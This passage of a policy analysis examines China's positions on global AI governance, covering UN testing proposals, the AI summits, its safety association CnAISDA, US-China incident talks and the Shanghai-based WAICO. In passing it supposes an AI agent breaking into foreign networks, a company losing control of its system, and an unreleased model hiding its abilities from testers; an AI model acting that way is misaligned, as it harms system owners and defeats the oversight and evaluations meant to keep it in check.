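In the 2023 initiative, China calls for testing based on the level of risk but doesn't say who should do it. The Shanghai Declaration is clearer, because it encourages countries to set up testing systems "in light of their national conditions".

China went furthest in the capacity-building plan of September 2024, where it supported "joint risk assessment" and common frameworks under the UN. This could in principle grow into something like a UN testing programme. But the actions China itself offered were more modest, such as sharing its policies and methods for testing, certification and regulation. The safety passage in the 2025 plan covers risk testing, shared information and emergency response, but doesn't mention the UN.

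China also proposes in that plan that leading AI countries build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept the results of another's tests. This could save a small ministry a great deal of work. But a Chinese company could also have its model assessed once in Shanghai and sell it in twenty countries, so buyers would still need someone who could judge whether the assessment was good.

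China doesn't ask in any of these documents for UN inspectors, outside access to unreleased models, or an international body that could stop a company from training or releasing a model. It does restrain its companies at home. Since 2023, for example, it has required security assessments of chatbots that could influence public opinion. But it presents such rules as a matter for each state to decide. The World Internet Conference's plan for a global platform with "oversight authority" therefore goes well beyond Chinese government policy, even though the organisation is based in Beijing.

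The Fudan researchers don't propose inspectors either, but they are franker than the officials about the UN's weaknesses. Fifty-three UN entities reported 729 AI projects in 2025, and no single department coordinates them, so the main channel is itself fragmented. Jiang and Jiang also point out that nobody has worked out how the UN's binding treaties apply to AI, such as how the ban on biological weapons applies to using AI to develop them. This would be a good task for the UN because it needs lawyers and scientists more than access to a laboratory, and China could propose it now.

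China is closer to the national institutes' view of testing than its language suggests. Like them, it expects governments to examine models and compare methods, but it objects to small groups setting the terms for everyone else.

### What "human control" covers

Chinese officials repeat human control more than any other safety idea. In 2023 China wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the white paper, China applies the idea only to weapons, although it also mentions a "red line of security and ethics" for AI in general. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese official made the same point about weapons at a summit on military AI, where China declined to join the declaration.

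Xi was more specific at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where he said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to look for promising signals. The conference chair's statement also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

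But Xi may mean something different by loss of control than the British institute does. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of scholars' comments from Stanford University, highlights an essay published in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before his speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. A government could pursue that by keeping officials in charge of important decisions, without ever testing whether a model would resist being switched off.

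Translation adds to the uncertainty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A promise to protect AI *anquan* can cover preventing a loss of control over a model, a leak of personal data, or chatbot output that the Party dislikes.

### Development and export controls

The table separates proposals by China and its partners on safety from their proposals on development and on technology restrictions.

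| Document or speech | Safety | Development | Restrictions and blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Human control, testing by level of risk | Equal right to develop AI, aid for developing countries | Against "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Assembly resolution, July 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Finance, training, research centres | For a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
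| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Testing by countries, action against misuse | Fair distribution of AI infrastructure | Against technical barriers |
| Wang's speech and plan, September 2024 | Joint risk assessment, UN frameworks | Ten workshops by the end of 2025 | Against "decoupling" |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Shared information, emergency response | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, data | Against technology barriers |
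| Ma's speech, September 2025 | Nothing specific | Equal right to AI development, training | Against "overstretching" national security |
| White paper, June 2026 | Human control of weapons, a "red line" | Closing the gap in AI | Against "small yards with high walls" |
| Jia's remarks, July 2026 | Nothing specific | Capacity-building | Free choice of AI products |

China raises development and restrictions every time, but safety only sometimes. Ma mentioned no dangers from AI itself when he launched a dialogue on AI governance. Jia's silence on them matters less, because he was speaking at a session about the gap between countries and only a summary of his remarks is public. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies said in 2024 that the Shanghai Declaration put the industry's development before security, which he called rare among AI initiatives, according to Yicai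 Global's *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (2024).

Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, makes a reasonable case for this order, arguing that uses of AI in health, farming and education are often more urgent for developing countries than debates about frontier models. Xiao Qian is a vice dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and her argument is close to the G77's.

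Xiao also describes export controls on advanced chips as a cause of new digital divides. Here China's interests start to differ from those of poorer countries. The American controls are aimed mainly at China, while in a country like Malawi, shortages of money, electricity and specialists limit AI long before American export licences do. The complaint still has some basis, because the Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 on model weights would also have capped chip sales to most of the world. Xiao also lists requirements to store data at home among the new barriers, which is even-handed, since China has some of the strictest.

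Jia's definition of digital sovereignty shows how the two subjects blend. He said it means countries can choose AI products freely "without being coerced into taking sides". For the South Centre, sovereignty over data means that a country controls its data as its own resource. A government that freely picks a Chinese model over an American one has exercised Jia's kind of sovereignty but still depends on a foreign supplier. His definition is useful to Chinese companies with products to sell, and many governments also want the freedom it describes.

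### Solidarity, rivalry or rule by states

Chinese officials present their position as a matter of principle. They say that China is a developing country, sides with other developing countries and defends the UN. China's record gives this account some support. CSIS finds that China took much the same position at Bletchley, at the Paris summit and in the General Assembly. China also held a first training workshop with the UN within about two months of the 2024 resolution, and nearly 40 countries attended.

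Jiang and Jiang accept this explanation without testing it. In their study, the United States wants to preserve its strategic advantage, the EU wants to be first to write the norms, and the OECD wants to dominate governance. They present only China as acting out of support for multilateralism, and treat its growing influence as a welcome result. They may be right about the others, but because they don't look for self-interest in China's case, their study provides little evidence about China's motives.

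Funding is better evidence of solidarity than speeches. China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, but this mainly reflects China's growth, because a formula based largely on national income sets each country's share. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds no major new financial commitments in the white paper and suggests that China wants to shape the principles of international order without paying as much to run it as the United States once did.

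A less flattering explanation, from CSIS, is that China's leaders see the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power while the United States withdraws. Standards that need everyone's agreement would dilute American influence. China released its 2025 plan three days after the American one, but the rivalry was already under way when Xi announced his initiative. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules the day before his announcement.

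The events of 2024 don't fit this so well. China backed the American resolution in the General Assembly that March, though it could have obstructed it, and the United States backed China's in July. Fu thanked the Americans for their "positive role" and, on the same occasion, strongly criticised their plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI. China seems able to work with the United States at the UN while also using the UN to criticise American policy.

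Analysts also disagree about how far the rivalry goes. Chatham House thinks China wants to rebalance the UN system and is not proposing an alternative to it. Tanner and colleagues see Chinese ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. The two views are compatible if China is building an alternative to American-led groups but still wants the UN at the centre.

Another explanation is that China prefers rules made by governments to rules made jointly with companies and civil society. Its position on internet governance is the precedent. ICANN, a private non-profit organisation, coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and China has argued for years that governments should have more say through the UN. In the white paper, it uses the same Chinese term for the UN's role in governing the internet and AI.

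The strongest objection to this account is that China invites everyone in, but the roles it offers outside government are limited. Under the last point of the 2025 plan, titled "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", companies hold dialogues and learn from each other, while think tanks create platforms for exchange. Nobody outside government takes part in decisions, though few Western governments would give companies a vote either.

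A preference for states explains much in China's documents, including the stress on sovereignty and the lack of inspectors or any way for citizens to complain about their own government's AI. It doesn't explain why China prefers the UN to the Network, whose members are also government bodies. Rivalry and exclusion explain that better, because China isn't a member of the Network and has many supporters in the General Assembly. China's solidarity with developing countries is probably sincere up to a point, but so far it has required China to give up very little.

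### Evidence that would tell them apart

Cases in which the motives would lead China to act differently are useful for judging which explanation is true. More speeches won't help, because Chinese officials would say much the same things whichever it was.

The proposed Global Fund for AI is the simplest test of China's motives. If China paid a large share and let recipients buy technology from anyone, solidarity would be a much more convincing explanation. If it paid only for projects that used Chinese suppliers, its contribution would look more like export promotion, though recipients might still welcome it.

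China's response to a common rule on incident reporting would help show its motives. Governments could propose, for example, that any company whose AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system must warn the victim within days. If China mainly wanted to weaken the United States, it would like this rule as long as most of the offenders were American, and lose interest once it applied to Alibaba. If China were concerned with state control, it might accept the rule but insist that companies report to Beijing first.

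China's handling of its own open models may show how seriously it takes frontier risks. In 2023 China called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms". DigiChina's contributors mention media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, but say it is unclear whether this is because of worry about AI escaping its developers' intentions. If China did restrict access for safety reasons, it would be taking frontier risks more seriously than most of its UN speeches suggest. It would also find it harder to argue that other countries' controls are only a tool of hegemony.

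If the United States returned to the UN's work on AI, China's response would also help show whether rivalry is its main motive. If it is, China should become less keen on a UN process that Americans help to lead. China's behaviour in 2024 suggests that it might not, but one friendly year is weak evidence.

China could use the consultations before the second Global Dialogue to be more precise. It could ask governments to agree on what human control of an AI system means and how a tester would check for it. It could also say whether companies and civil society groups should help draft that agreement.

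## China at the AI summits and in talks with the United States

China has attended all four AI summits since 2023 and endorsed the text open to it at every one except Seoul. The United States has endorsed the text at every summit except Paris.

| Summit | China's representative | Text open to China | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
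| Seoul, May 2024 | Not named on the official list | Ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China was controversial in Britain. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that his predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised the invitation. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

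Wu Zhaohui shared the stage with US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo at the opening session. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, took the last remark as a reference to American chip export controls. Wu's delegation also urged governments to give developing countries more representation in AI governance. It offered to help create "an international mechanism with universal participation", according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

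China gave up little by signing the declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the participating governments recognise that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances, and developers bear the main responsibility for safety. The governments also welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, which is close to what Wu's delegation wanted. The declaration mentions the UN only in reference to its development goals, so China was willing from the start to sign an AI text that gave the UN no special role.

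Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor on the UN's advisory body, thought the declaration reflected the principles of China's own initiative, including sovereign equality, according to Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). That reading is generous, since the declaration doesn't mention sovereignty. Ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, were low- or middle-income, so the delegation had a point about representation.

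On the second day, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the official group photograph. China's science ministry later said that he had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to The Japan Times (2023). Both accounts can be true because, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting and not to the smaller session for leaders.

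The leaders' session mattered more than the photograph because it began the work that became the Network, and China was not invited. The session dealt with safety testing, and six months later in Seoul, leaders cited its results when they announced their plan for a network of institutes.

### Seoul

Accounts of the Seoul summit often mix up its documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has the full texts and the signatories. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the statement of intent that led to the Network. China could not have signed either document, because the hosts had again invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

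Ministers met the next day, with China taking part. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate statement, but China did not. The British government's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 20 governments as participants. All of them except China adopted the statement, as did eight countries that are not on the list, so China probably could have signed and chose not to.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* states that Chinese representatives signed both ministerial and business statements. But China isn't on the official list of signatories, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreements. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of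 Internal Affairs and Communications, agrees with MLex. The confusion may have arisen because Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed a set of safety commitments for developers at the summit.

In *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a brief for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, Kong (2025) suggests that China refused because it thought the proposed framework left out its perspective and that of developing countries.

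The first half of this is plausible. Leaders had agreed on the plan for a network the day before, without China. Ministers then affirmed the "unique role of AI safety institutes" when China had no such institute. By signing, China would have approved a project that others had designed and that it had no clear way to join.

The half about developing countries is harder to believe. Nine low- and middle-income countries adopted the ministerial statement: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. In it, ministers promised to work with developing countries on research and training, and called for testing methods that consider cultural and linguistic diversity. These nine governments may have had little influence on the draft, but none objected strongly enough to refuse it. China also signed at Bletchley alongside a similar mix of countries.

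China may instead have disliked what the ministers promised. At Bletchley, governments had mostly agreed to study risks and consult each other. In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China prefers each government to decide how to examine its own companies, and it may not have wanted to measure Chinese companies against thresholds set largely by Americans and Europeans. This explanation fits the rest of China's behaviour, but it is as much a guess as Kong's.

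Objections to the phrase "democratic values" can't be the reason China didn't sign the ministers' text, because the phrase isn't in it. It appears in the leaders' declaration, which China was never in a position to sign.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments for AI developers. An industry alliance guided by a government ministry organised the domestic version. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the original commitments around the time of the Paris summit.

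### Paris

China sent a much more senior official to Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was a member of the Communist Party's Politburo and Xi Jinping's special representative. But his speech was general. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he called for AI for good, more cooperation on innovation, wider sharing of benefits and better global governance, and invited developers to a conference in Shanghai.

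The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) suited China almost perfectly. Participants acknowledged the UN's resolutions on AI, supported capacity-building for developing countries, and reaffirmed their commitment to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They also listed China's World AI Conference among the events they looked forward to. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they didn't promise any testing or include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

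China signed a text praising the Seoul summit nine months after declining to adopt that summit's ministerial statement. This makes it less likely that China objected to the summits themselves or to discussing AI safety at them.

*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that some observers were surprised that China signed while the United States and Britain did not. In hindsight, the surprise seems misplaced. US vice president JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and told countries that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. That criticism of the text was fair, though Britain may have had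 other reasons for not signing.

Chinese state media took advantage of the American absence, which *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) presented as a reason why Xi's 2023 initiative mattered more than ever. China had gained a reputation for cooperation by signing a statement that imposed no obligations on it.

### New Delhi

Before the New Delhi summit, India's consul general in Shanghai called China's decision to attend a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*. China again sent a vice minister, Chen Jiachang, who presented Xi's initiative and outlined China's achievements in AI, according to I-AIIG (2026), a Tsinghua University research institute that also sent people to the summit.

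Few other Chinese participants seem to have come. One attendee called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, so the low turnout is only weak evidence of a lack of interest.

China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later figure of 91. The declaration is not binding, although a picture caption in Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* calls it a treaty.

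China endorsed the declaration even though it doesn't mention the UN, which China calls the main channel for AI governance. It had done much the same at Bletchley. China evidently prefers texts that give the UN a role, but it will sign ones that don't. The declaration does call for respect for national sovereignty, which may matter more to Beijing.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It adopted the ministerial statement in Seoul and could try to revive that statement's plans for thresholds and outside evaluations. That would be a good test of China's position, because the only text China has refused was the one with the most detailed promises about frontier models. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, though. The American position has changed since Seoul, and a text that both countries would sign in 2027 might contain very little.

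### China's answer to the safety institutes

China also used the Paris summit in February 2025 to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study based on dozens of interviews. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but that is when the Carnegie study came out.

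Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to a small group of well-connected experts. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 several signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. When Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, these experts began to want a Chinese counterpart.

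The idea came up in public at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal to create a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA settled the contest by including existing institutions in a network, so the government did not have to choose between them.

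Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is also a member, although it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide support services or to represent industry among the safety experts.

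Some of the people involved have warned of catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Others who have warned of catastrophe include Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Zeng Yi, who helped lead the World Internet Conference's plan for a UN safety system. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the association's main public advocate.

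It is doubtful whether CnAISDA counts as an AI safety institute. Fu says it has government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but outsiders do not seem to know which part of the government supports it. In June 2025 it had no apparent staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees. Its website was only in English.

CnAISDA didn't test models, although some of its members did. These members checked for output that the Chinese government considers harmful, and in some cases for whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so CnAISDA's network structure isn't unusual. It differs from other institutes in that its main job is to represent China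 abroad.

The name seems to have been chosen with this in mind. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, and after it in Chinese.

The proposals that CnAISDA presented in Paris are bolder than the Chinese government's own policy papers, but they do not commit the government. The UN would be the central platform for consultations, while safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Scientists and governments would agree on red lines and set warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. The international community would be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Leading countries would also help others build platforms for safety testing, which would be more useful to a country like Kenya than most of what governments promised in Paris.

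Fu, CnAISDA's champion, is closer to the official line on open models. She disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that openly releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find. Both points are true, and her argument also suits Chinese companies, which are among the leading developers of open models.

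Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. They also see signs that China's leaders are listening to its experts. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, only the second on the subject, leaders discussed "unprecedented risks" and the need for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi called for the same three measures in July 2026. It is hard to tell from outside how much CnAISDA influenced this language.

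### Outside the Network

CnAISDA has no formal connection with the Network, and it is unclear whether China has ever asked to join. Politics is a more likely reason for China's absence than its lack of an institute in 2024, since Kenya joined without one. The Network grew out of meetings of American allies and partners, and the American testing center now takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence.

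American export controls are another obstacle. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's most capable members, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that the US government considers a security concern. An American official might reasonably avoid any joint project that includes the academy.

Other members have more freedom to work with China. Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. These contacts can continue without American approval, although Fu (2025) complains in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms".

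China's absence from the Network does more harm to the sharing of unpublished findings than to testing. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open Chinese model, and Chinese testers can read the Network's published guidance. But if a Chinese laboratory found that an unreleased model was hiding its abilities from testers, for example, the Network would offer it no established way to warn the others.

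### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to build their own channel for warnings of that kind. Earlier, American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes.

Two months before the agreement with Biden, China declined to sign a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. Nearly 100 countries took part, and the document included the principle that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China may have objected to something else in the document, but on nuclear weapons it accepted an agreement with the United States after declining one meant for all countries.

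After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Xi and President Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments described the results differently. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which its science ministry had already demanded in 2021. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

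Relying on Bessent's version would be unwise until both governments put it in writing. "Joint guardrails" could mean anything from a rule about nuclear weapons to a limit on what AI agents may do online. The incident channel is the most concrete result, because it can work even if the governments never agree on a definition of human control.

If an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company broke into an American power company's network, officials in Washington could easily mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing explaining that a company had lost control of its system might prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to notice the breach and tell its government, the government would have to admit it to a rival, and the Americans would have to believe the explanation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited almost a month after recording the breach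 before it told a friendly government, which is far too slow for a crisis.

Drexel was sceptical about such cooperation even in 2023. He said American diplomats often complain that China treats shared problems, such as climate change and biological risks, as bargaining chips in its rivalry with the United States. The complaint has some basis, since China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. It could suspend the AI channel too, perhaps when the channel was most needed.

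Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 despite their poor relations. I think this precedent is the better guide, at least for incidents, because neither government gains from a war that a company's software started by accident.

### Countries outside the room

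The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If they agreed on a limit for frontier models and kept to it, a country like Malawi would probably be safer than any UN text has made it so far. It would benefit from better safeguards against engineered pathogens, for example, without taking part in the talks.

But the two governments will naturally discuss the dangers that worry them most. Neither has much reason to raise unsafe medical answers in Chichewa or the misuse of facial recognition in Uganda. Other countries might also never learn what the guardrails are, especially if they concern military systems.

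A more immediate problem is that nothing announced so far suggests either government would use the new channel to warn a third country about an incident. Australia, an American ally and a member of the Network, learned of the Medicare breach only from the company, nearly three months after the break-in. A country with weaker ties to Washington or Beijing could expect to wait longer. Both governments would also have reasons to keep an incident quiet, such as protecting a leading company from embarrassment or hiding what its models can do.

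The talks are slightly awkward for both sides. China tells developing countries that every state should have an equal part in governing AI, yet it discusses some of the gravest risks with the United States alone. China can do this and still call the UN the main channel, but its partners in the G77 could fairly ask it to report on the talks. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, partly on grounds of sovereignty, yet it now seems willing to discuss limits on AI with its chief rival, though not with the other 191 members of the UN.

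Trager's example shows how a deal between two powers can come to include others. In 1967 the Americans and the Soviets presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly then endorsed the treaty. Many of those countries still complain, with good reason, that the nuclear powers have neglected disarmament, but they got more than they would have from a private agreement between the two powers.

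Developing countries could ask for something similar at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The United States and China could promise to share whatever definition of an AI incident they settle on, and to warn any country harmed by a system from one of their companies. Neither promise would require them to reveal how their models work.

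## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its relation to the UN

China discusses some of the most serious AI risks only with the United States, but it has also founded an organisation that any country can join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN, so it is a good test of what China means when it calls the UN the main channel for AI governance.

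### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In June 2026, the government said it was speeding up preparations, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described as a major step in practising multilateralism. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

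Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. An August list published by SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, had 37 founding members. By November the Chinese government counted 38.

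A country that signs a treaty like this usually has to approve it at home before it is bound. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). *Beijing Daily* (2026) printed the decision, which is a single sentence with no conditions. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, as Yicai (2026) reported.

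Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order accepting the agreement, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. Sputnik (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry will notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

When announcing their approval, neither government said how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. Guo was still talking about getting the organisation running, so many of the "founding members" may have signed the agreement but not yet ratified it. China has set up an organisation quickly before. The International Organization for Mediation opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, about five months after governments signed its convention.

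### Who controls it

The founding agreement is public. SESEC cites a copy on Digital Watch's website, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed its purposes and functions.

WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can become a member.

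SESEC's summary covers these points, but neither it nor the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement covers how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how a member can leave. These rules will affect China's control over WAICO far more than the rules on observers.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in Beijing in 2016, shows why voting rules and funding matter. Votes there depend largely on how much capital each member has put in. China has about 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone. It would have no such veto in an organisation that gave each member one vote, but the other members might still hesitate to outvote China if it paid most of the budget.

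### Does it do anything for safety?

Safety is one of WAICO's aims, but its main functions hardly address it. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet countries, members want to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development.

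SESEC gives three priorities for the organisation's work:

- capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it
- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact

WAICO is mainly an organisation for capacity-building and industrial cooperation. None of these descriptions of it includes testing models, inspecting companies or collecting incident reports. The second priority could help an agriculture ministry find a tool that recognises crop diseases, for example, but somebody else would have to check whether the tool worked.

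The Council could give WAICO a safety role later by setting up a working group. Incident reporting would be a good subject because almost none of the members belong to the Network, and it would require little more than a shared definition and a list of contacts. Work on technical standards might also help, depending on the standard. A common method of testing chatbots for dangerous medical advice would make people safer, but a common data format probably wouldn't.

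China released several other documents at the July conference, including an initiative on "Agent Mutual Trust, Interconnection, and Interoperability", according to India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. If the initiative leads to rules requiring AI agents to identify themselves, the victim of a break-in might find it easier to trace the company responsible. But the initiative is separate from WAICO's founding agreement.

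The most concrete promises in Shanghai also came from China rather than from WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. He also promised centres for AI applications with the African Union and other regional groups, and plans to bring Mazu, a Chinese severe-weather warning system, to 30 countries. The training offer averages a thousand places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the G77. That could help a small ministry considerably if the training is good, though nothing in the promise suggests that any of it would cover testing AI.

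### Nearly half of humanity?

SESEC repeats an estimate from a Chinese centre for scientific exchange that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The table adds up the members' populations using UN estimates and, like SESEC, counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Members | Population in 2026 (millions, rounded) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
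| Asia | 16 | 2,500 | 30% |
| Africa | 13 | 560 | 7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 260 | 3% |
| Europe | 3 | 20 | Under 1% |
| Total | 37 | 3,340 | 40% |

The members have about 40 percent of the world's people and a similar share of its land. Their combined population is about 800 million short of half the world's. The 38th member can't make up the difference, because India is the only unlisted country with that many people. Without China, the members' share of the world's people falls to 23 percent.

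The estimate is roughly right for developing countries alone. In July 2025, the World Bank classified only three of the members (Brunei, Oman and Russia) as high-income. The low- and middle-income members have about 46 percent of the people in developing countries, while the Network's members have less than 1 percent.

But fewer than a quarter of the developing countries in the G77 had joined by August. Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines had not joined, nor had India. WAICO gives a large part of the developing world a place in an AI organisation, but it can't represent all of it.

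### Why Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa joined

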